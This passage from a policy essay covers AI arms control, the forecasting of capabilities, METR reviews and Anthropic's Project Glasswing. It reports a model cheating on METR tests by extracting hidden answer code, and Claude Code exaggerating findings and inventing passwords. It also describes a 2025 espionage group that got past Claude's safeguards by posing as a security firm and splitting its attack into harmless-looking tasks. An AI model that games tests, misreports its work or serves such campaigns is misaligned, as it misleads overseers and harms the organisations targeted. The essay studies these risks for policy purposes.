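In the most useful experiment, a developer would train two versions of a leading general-purpose model and try to exclude the ability to write exploits from only one of them. An agreement could realistically rely on separation if the restricted version were no better at exploitation than a much older model but still matched the other version at programming, finding flaws and repairing them. The gap between Opus 5's skill at finding flaws and its skill at exploiting them is a reason to try the experiment.

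For removal to matter between states, restoring the ability would also have to take a well-funded state longer than a rival needs to notice and react. The same reasoning applies to nuclear inspectors, who only need to make building a bomb slow enough that other governments can respond. No published removal method comes close to causing that much delay, since researchers have measured durability in hours of work on a few chips.

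Epoch AI suggests studying the common factor in test scores by finding a test of something unusual that developers have not trained for, then checking whether scores on it follow general capability. If they did not, abilities would be more separate than they appear on existing tests, and developers could more plausibly leave one out. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tests count as unusual.

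Even if methods for removing individual capabilities worked well, some abilities could not be separated from each other. A model that can't look for weaknesses in a cipher can't provide much evidence that the cipher is strong, so governments that wanted this evidence would also have to accept the model's ability to attack ciphers.

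## Whether capabilities can be known before they appear

Developers can leave a capability out of a model only if they know to look for it. Negotiators need that knowledge even earlier, because they have to write a treaty's categories before the things in those categories exist. The negotiators of START II could write rules in 1993 for 2003 because engineers decide how many warheads a missile will carry, but nobody decides in the same way what a language model will be able to do.

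### The dispute over sudden jumps

Researchers began arguing in 2022 about whether AI abilities appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, because their results show no trend. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two indicators from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, intended to measure this pattern: "linearity", which is high when scores improve steadily with size, and "breakthroughness", which is high when models succeed only above a certain size.

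In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps were a "mirage" created by the choice of score. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and the tester gives credit only for completing all of them. A model that succeeds at each step with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
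| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A tester who gave the 0.6 model 20 attempts would have about a one-in-nine chance of seeing it finish even once, and would probably report that it couldn't do the task. Scoring each step separately would show the skill growing all along.

This makes abilities easier to foresee, but only if testers know what the steps are and can measure them precisely. If the estimated success rate for each step is 1 percent too high, the estimate for a ten-step task is about 10 percent too high. Even if the jump comes from the scoring, it matters to a government whose command network is the target, because an intruder who completes only eight of ten steps has not cut it off from its missiles.

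Some jumps in capability don't depend on how performance is scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. A developer who knew that minimum could anticipate the jump. But the retrieval problem is artificial, and no such minimum is known for a practical task such as breaking into a computer network.

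### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Developers are fairly good at predicting how well a larger model will guess the next piece of text. The average error, called the loss, tends to fall along a smooth curve as they add compute and data. It is much harder to predict how well a model with a given loss will perform a particular task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple linear trend only 39 percent of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

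*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that models get worse at some tasks as they grow, and at others get worse before they get better. Carefully chosen scores reduce this irregularity without removing it. However, the overview also reports that loss corresponds to capability across models of different sizes and designs if they were all trained on the same data. A developer can use this to forecast its own next model, but a rival government usually can't because it doesn't know what data the developer used.

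*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the best reason for optimism. Its method trains a neural network on the records of openly available models to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. The average error in predicting accuracy on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for the standard curves, and the method also worked on tasks and model families that were new to it. However, it needs a model's scores on the task so far, so someone must already have written a test for the ability. A low average error across 66 tasks is also weak evidence that the method can predict a sudden jump on one of them.

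Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that models' scores on different tests tend to rise together. This makes a single ability harder for developers to remove but easier to foresee. Skill at writing exploits may be hard both to remove and to foresee. It seems closely tied to programming, yet Anthropic counted two working Firefox exploits from one model and 181 from the next.

### How forecasters have done

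Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. In August 2025, as part of a forecasting panel, he estimated that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. Most other forecasters had expected even less.

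Predictions about mathematical research were further off. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-produced solution to one of the Prize problems. Todd had given a 7 percent chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

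Todd attributes his early errors partly to assuming that the faster progress of 2024 might not last, and partly to misreading low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20, so an ability can look negligible a few steps before it becomes strong. A score that starts at 2 percent and doubles five times reaches 64 percent, whereas adding two points five times would bring it only to 12.

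Some forecasts of AI capabilities have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, almost exactly right. Forecasts for several other tests were fairly close. The exception was Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills and is, of the tests compared, the closest to the abilities that could threaten a nuclear command network. Its median forecast was 20 points too low.

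Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison, being only slightly too optimistic. But their forecasts would have been little use to a negotiator in early 2025, who had good reason to discount predictions from people with something to sell. All of these forecasts also concerned abilities that people had already thought to ask about, while a treaty would also have to deal with abilities that nobody had named.

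### What tests of a finished model can miss

Governments could wait until a model exists and then test it, but the results would only set a lower limit on what the model can do. A model that fails a test may still have the ability, because the testers may not have found the right way to use it.

People keep finding better ways to use a model after it has been trained. They can write clearer prompts, let it compute for longer, give it tools for checking its own work, or train it a little more on the task. In the ten-step example, a tool that raised the success rate at each step from 0.8 to 0.95 would raise the chance of completing the task from 11 to 60 percent without any change to the model. A test run before the tool existed would have measured only the 11 percent chance.

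Testers can also miss a capability because they make too few attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of finding a way into a certain program each time it tries. There is about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that it fails in all of a tester's 100 attempts, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. An attacker with a copy of the program could make all of them in private, where failures would have little consequence and alert nobody.

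Models can also distort the measurement by cheating. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

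A model's test score can depend heavily on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its score is 40 percent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 57 percent if the tester leaves out the tasks where it cheated, and 70 percent if the tester counts them as successes. A government worried about cyberattacks may learn the most from the cheating, since a model that exploits flaws in its test has shown some skill at exploiting flaws.

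The problem seems to be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes periodic reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models, and METR has reviewed several of the reports' central claims. The reviews show how much confidence a well-informed outsider can currently have in them.

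In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. Part of the case rested on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Such evidence comes too late for a rule that has to apply before release.

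The next report, in August, covered models up to mid-July. It rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as low rather than very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

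METR published its assessment of the misalignment claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's report was far from enough to rule out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

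If limited capability is the main reason for reassurance, the reassurance depends on accurate measurement of capability. A second review, from November, shows that this measurement can be uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic provided extensive private data, agrees that the risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

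According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to put it together. Anthropic had invited METR in as a reviewer, but a rival government's inspectors would probably see less evidence and be more suspicious.

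Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the problem is more basic: there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. These reviews concern accidents and loss of control, not attacks on a rival's forces, but a treaty threshold for cyber skill would depend on the same kind of testing.

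### Agreed Statement D

Arms control has dealt with unforeseen technology before. The negotiators of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty knew that someone might one day shoot down missiles with something other than radar-guided interceptors, but they did not try to guess what it would be. Agreed Statement D, printed in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), covers future defences "based on other physical principles" whose components could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If either side created such a system, specific limits on it would be "subject to discussion" in a joint commission and then to agreement as a treaty amendment.

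This worked until one side wanted the new technology. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that included lasers and weapons in space. According to a summary by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, the treaty prohibited the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences. The question was whether the prohibition covered technologies that did not exist in 1972.

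American officials had told Congress and the country's allies that it did. In October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, suggested on television that Statement D allowed the United States to develop and test the new systems. The next day the arms control adviser Paul Nitze warned McFarlane, in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, that this was far from what the administration had been saying.

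Both readings had some basis in the text. On the narrow reading, the treaty defined a missile defence by its function, so a laser that could do an interceptor's job was already subject to the ban on space-based systems. On this reading, Statement D only added that a state could develop new systems at fixed sites on land but not deploy them until the parties had agreed on limits. Supporters of the broad reading replied that Statement D would be superfluous if the treaty's definition already covered future systems. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) makes this argument, but it is hardly neutral, since it also describes testing for the Strategic Defense Initiative as vital to national survival.

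Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading. PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024), a Russian account, describes missile defence as the main reason Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev reached no agreement at their 1985 and 1986 summits.

Officials also disagreed about systems that combined old and new parts. Some argued that a launcher counted as a new kind of component because it carried a new kind of sensor. A document in the State Department's published records treats this reasoning sceptically and notes that some people wanted an interpretation even broader than the "broad" interpretation.

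By 1987 Nitze had concluded that the central question was what counts as a component, not which reading of the treaty to choose. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that John Rhinelander, who had also helped to negotiate the treaty, agreed with him when they met. Nitze had discussed a solution with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. The two governments would list the new technologies, such as lasers and particle beams, and set a capability threshold for each, as the treaty had done for radars.

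Negotiators of an agreement on AI would soon have to decide how to classify components. If an attack on a command network has ten steps and a model can do eight of them, the model might count as a weapon, a component of one or an ordinary programming tool. Its classification could change if someone connected the model to a second program that did the other two steps.

Statement D also relied on a delay between development and deployment. A laser on a test range does not threaten anyone's missiles, and building enough lasers to matter would take years, leaving diplomats time to talk. An AI model, by contrast, is ready to use soon after its training ends. Under a similar rule for AI, the parties would need to start discussions before training, when they know least about what the model will be able to do.

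### Lists, revisions and conditional commitments

Negotiators who can't foresee a technology have roughly three ways to write rules for it.

| Approach | What the parties settle in advance | What happens when something new appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Particular objects or numbers | The rule applies only if its wording happens to fit |
| Regular revision | A procedure for changing the list | The parties meet and try to amend it |
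| Conditional commitment | A trigger and a response | The response begins once someone detects the trigger |

A fixed list is the easiest to check. The ceiling on radars remained meaningful for decades because the physics of radar did not change. In AI, a fixed number becomes outdated much sooner. Compute thresholds already have, because developers keep finding more efficient methods. A list of named abilities would also omit any that its drafters had not imagined.

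Treaties can be revised to correct this, but usually after the event. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its lists the year after the attack in Salisbury. In the 1990s the United States and Russia clarified which defences against shorter-range missiles the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed. *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* explains that systems with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second would be unrestricted if neither side tested them against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second or with ranges above 3,500 kilometres. For faster interceptors, which were harder to classify, each country still had to judge for itself whether its systems complied.

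Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports of 2026. A company can make such changes alone, but two governments would both have to agree to them, and the one that is ahead in a new technology has the least reason to agree.

Conditional commitments avoid some of the delay because the parties agree on the response before they know who will be ahead. AI companies' capability thresholds work this way, and so did Statement D. But a party may change its mind as the trigger approaches. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a charge by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change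 as necessary for flexibility. A company under commercial pressure may need that flexibility, but a rival government could not rely on a promise that allowed it.

The trigger must also come early enough. A rule that took effect when a model produced ten working Firefox exploits would have given no warning between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Negotiators could set the trigger much lower, or require tests during training instead of only at the end. Either choice would cause more false alarms and require more intrusive inspection.

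Governments may not need to foresee abilities in much detail, because they already know which results they fear. A rule could cover any system able to disable a nuclear command network or locate hidden missiles, whatever techniques it used, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty covered any system for countering ballistic missiles. Testers would still have to decide whether a model fell under the rule, and the parties would need to agree in advance on what each could do while they disputed this. The state that is ahead has little reason to accept limits if it may use a new system until both sides agree on them. But if both sides must approve a system before anyone uses it, the state that is behind can block it indefinitely, even if its main use is to recognise false alarms.

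## How far effects depend on who deploys a capability, and how

Whether a system can disable a nuclear command network depends partly on how well the network's operators have maintained it. For example, in Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Claude Mythos Preview exploited flaws in an old version of the browser. Mozilla had already fixed them in the next version, so the exploits would not have worked against a user who had updated. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those two, the model used others and still outperformed its predecessors, so fixing only the most useful flaws would not have kept it out.

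If a capability had roughly the same effect whoever used it, two governments could judge it once and write that judgment into a treaty. The ability to find and exploit software flaws is a good test of whether the effect depends on the user, because attackers and defenders both use it and some figures are public for each side.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic says it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws, but the model was far ahead of its predecessor, Opus 4.6. In one internal test, Carlini and colleagues ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully updated programs. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way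 into a program overnight, and had a working exploit by morning.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at developing exploits as a main reason for restricting its release. The company's scaling policy did not require the restriction.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme that replaced a general release and was meant to give defenders a head start. On 7 April the company gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It committed up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic monitored partners for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because a defender testing a network makes many of the same requests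 as an intruder.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in June. In October, the company moved to three tiers of access for security professionals.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) credits Anthropic with trying to act responsibly but objects that a private company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If the company missed something in a hospital's software, the people harmed would have had no say in those decisions.

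### Repairs lag behind discoveries

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94 percent of those to be real, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026). The dashboard describes human review as the slowest step.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, examined the public list behind the dashboard. He found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the total number of findings grew by nearly 12,000 between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed grew by 15.

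Anthropic gives a higher figure, 629 repaired out of 5,087 reported, or about one in eight. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while Garrity counted only entries with the status "fixed". Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own software. Many reports were only weeks old, so the share repaired will probably rise. However, a fix protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic's dashboard does not measure how many do.

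Some of the reports are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as minor. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that checks each finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 problems it reported. He is describing his own product, but his account suggests that the benefit of such a model depends a lot on how much its operator checks the findings.

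AI does not yet remove this bottleneck by also writing the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Six difficult cases can't establish a general failure rate, but they suggest that skilled people still have to review the repairs.

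A repair can even help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the public identifier of a known flaw and a reference to the code change that fixed it, and the model wrote a working exploit without further help. One such exploit, for the Linux operating system, cost under $2,000 and took less than a day, where a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks. Suppose a hospital installs updates 30 days after their release. Cutting the time to write an exploit from 14 days to one would lengthen the hospital's exposure from 16 days to 29.

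### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers had already used a less capable model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets its models write and run programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

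People chose the targets, and Claude Code then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code did 80 to 90 percent of the work. In an example from Anthropic's full report, it took one to four hours to find a weakness and prepare an attack, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the next step. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools.

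The operators got past the model's safeguards by claiming to work for a security company and dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had described this weakness in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell a marketer from a fraudster, because the harm lies in the link or attachment that the sender adds later. They conclude that defences belong mainly outside the model, for example in email filters. Anthropic caught the group from outside the model, by noticing a sustained pattern of activity. It banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days and warned the affected organisations.

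The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor on where to put defences, but the choice of model can still matter. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the operators had to check its work. The same group with the same plan would probably have got further with a more reliable model.

### Why more searching can favour attackers first and defenders later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examine what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. In simple models of land invasions and cyberattacks, growth in investment favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high ones. In a land war, a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole border. In software, the attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not already found and repaired. The two sides mostly find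 different flaws when they search a little, but when both search thoroughly, the defender finds nearly all the flaws the attacker does.

AI acts like an increase in investment for both sides because it makes searching cheap. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker finds each with probability *a*, the defender finds each with probability *d*, and the defender repairs a share *r* of the flaws it finds before the attack. If the two searches are independent, the attacker can expect to have

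usable flaws = 100 × *a* × (1 − *r* × *d*)

| Chance of finding each flaw | All found flaws repaired | Half repaired | One in eight repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both sides 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| Both sides 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 | 79.9 |
| Attacker 0.1, defender 0.9 | 1 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Attacker 0.9, defender 0.1 | 81 | 85.5 | 88.9 |

If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, better searching by both sides first hurts the defender and then helps it, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expect. When both sides search equally well and the defender repairs a share *r* of the flaws it finds, the number of usable flaws starts to fall only once each side's chance of finding a flaw exceeds 1/(2*r*). If the defender repairs half of what it finds or less, that chance can never exceed the threshold, so every improvement in searching helps the attacker. By Anthropic's own count,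 maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the reported flaws by November, though that share should rise with time.

Attackers and defenders may find many of the same flaws if they use similar models. Mythos Preview's runs on Firefox kept settling on the same two flaws, and VulnCheck's count of duplicate findings on Anthropic's list rose from two to 1,670 in two months. Garrity takes the increase as a sign that other people find the same flaws while the reports wait. Overlap helps a defender that makes repairs quickly, because it will already have fixed the attacker's best flaws, but it doesn't help a defender with a long list and no time to work through it.

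Even nine usable flaws could be too many for a nuclear command network, because an attacker may need only one. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is about the direction of change, not whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A head start and a rival's view of it

Project Glasswing was an attempt to put defenders in the table's fourth row, where they search well for flaws and attackers do not. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, though the measure mostly reflects skill at writing exploits. If other developers kept to the trend, the head start would have ended around November 2026, when most of the flaws on Anthropic's public list still had no recorded fix. The partners may have fixed a larger share of the flaws in their own software.

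A programme that gives defenders a head start against criminals could look to the Chinese government like an opportunity for the United States to learn first about flaws in software that both countries use. All eleven launch partners are American. Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, and it discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. Repairs to open-source programs are public, so Chinese users benefit from them too. But only China can repair its own military software, and a Chinese official would have to consider the table's last row, in which the attacker searches well for flaws and the defender does not.

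A company deciding on a release and a diplomat concerned with crisis stability could therefore reasonably disagree about who should get the model first.

### When anyone can run the model

Anthropic could ban the espionage group because the group was using a service the company controlled. It could not have done so if the group had been running its own copy of a model with public weights. Anyone with a model's weights (its parameters) and suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and pass it on. The developer can't monitor or recall these copies.

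A programme like Glasswing therefore works only until someone publishes a comparable model. Public models may already have some of Mythos Preview's abilities. Epoch AI reports a claim by AISLE, a security startup, that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one, and much easier than writing a reliable exploit. Epoch AI finds that Mythos Preview's clearest advance is in writing exploits. Restricting access may still have delayed the spread of that ability more than the spread of flaw finding.

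Public weights also help some defenders. A defence ministry could run an open model on an isolated network without sending secret code to a foreign company, and a small nuclear power that American companies refuse to serve might have no other way to find the flaws in its own software. Publishing the weights would move such a state from the last row of the table to the third. That would cut the number of flaws the attacker can use from 81 to 9 if the state repairs everything it finds, but only from 88.9 to 79.9 if it repairs one in eight. Whether publication makes a nuclear rivalry safer could therefore depend on whether the weaker side has enough programmers to make the repairs.

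### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

The effect on a crisis also depends on what leaders believe about the flaws they have found. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer studied this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), using a wargame with 580 players. Teams played the leaders of a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The four versions of the game differed in whether a team had a cyber exploit against the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system had a vulnerability.

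Teams that had an exploit and trusted it too much posed a greater danger than teams that feared a vulnerability, because this trust encouraged them to wage more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Fear of a vulnerability did not create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but vulnerability did, to a lesser degree, encourage teams to give commanders advance authority to launch or to automate the launch process.

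So the same flaw had different effects on the side that could exploit it and the side whose systems contained it. The danger for the exploiting side was overconfidence, which a rival's repairs could reduce. A general who knows that the other country is using AI to search its own networks has less reason to expect last month's exploit to work. If leaders consider this, giving defenders better tools could restrain attackers even before the defenders have found every flaw. Leaders who don't know about the repairs would remain overconfident.

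A game like this can show whether changing one condition changes how people reason in an otherwise similar crisis, and it can reveal options that theorists overlooked. It cannot show how likely a nuclear war is, because the players risked nothing, the country was fictional, and the exploit was assumed to work, whereas a real president would have to ask whether it still did. The finding that vulnerable teams did not rush to strike first is mildly reassuring, but too weak to base nuclear force planning on.

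### Abilities that matter under almost any deployment

Some people would accept all of this about software and still want to judge certain capabilities regardless of who deploys them. Software is unusual because defenders can repair it, often within days. If a defence is impossible or takes years, giving defenders the capability first helps very little.

That sets *r* to zero in the formula, so the attacker has 100 × *a* usable flaws however well the defender searches. Only the attacker's access still matters, and no one could control that either if the weights were published or stolen. An ability that is easy to copy, hard to defend against and impossible to recall would therefore have nearly the same effect however it was deployed. The ability to design a new pathogen might come close to this, since people cannot install an update against a disease, and a vaccine takes time to develop and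 distribute.

Some software also fits this description. Carlini and colleagues advise organisations to plan for serious flaws in old programs that their developers no longer support. A command network built on such programs might go unrepaired for years, so a model that could break into it would be a threat no matter how cautiously Anthropic or anyone else released the model.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the AI Security Institute found Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out attacks on well-defended networks by itself. The autonomous attacks in Anthropic's system card were against small networks with weak security. The capability had a large effect on those networks but much less on hardened ones, at least in April 2026. This suggests that effects depend on deployment for now, but that could change if attacking models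 improve faster than militaries can strengthen their defences.

The argument from deployment also depends on someone being able to choose a safe deployment. For a commercial service, the developer makes that choice. Between rival states, the armed forces of the state that owns the capability make it, and the other state has no say in it.

### Evidence that would separate strong dependence from weak

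Glasswing resembled an experiment, although nobody designed it as one. About 50 organisations received the model in April and about 150 more from June, while many similar organisations received nothing. Once comparable models became widely available, researchers could compare how often intruders broke into organisations in each group. Far fewer break-ins in the first group would mean that early access matters a great deal, while equal rates across all three would mean that the capability has much the same effect regardless of who gets it first. Anthropic chose large and important organisations, which differ from others in many ways, so a lottery among qualified applicants would give a clearer answer.

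Recorded flaws rose sharply in the first half of 2026, but the number that attackers exploited did not grow from the year before, Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026). By November, VulnCheck had found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. These figures fit two explanations. Restricted access may have kept exploits out of attackers' hands, or attackers may already have had more flaws than they needed, in which case a better tool for finding them would change little. If an equally capable model were released with public weights and the number of exploited flaws jumped soon afterwards, that would suggest the restriction had been working.

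For nuclear forces, a government could run the test itself. It could build a copy of its command network, let its defenders use a model to repair the network for a set period, and then have a separate team attack with the same model. Repeating the exercise with head starts of one, six and twelve months would show how much extra repair time helps. If the attackers' success rate fell from 90 percent to 10 percent, the ability's effect would depend heavily on how the model was deployed, but if the rate stayed at 90 percent, the ability would endanger that network under any release plan. A government would almost certainly keep such results secret, so its rivals would have to run the exercise on their own networks.
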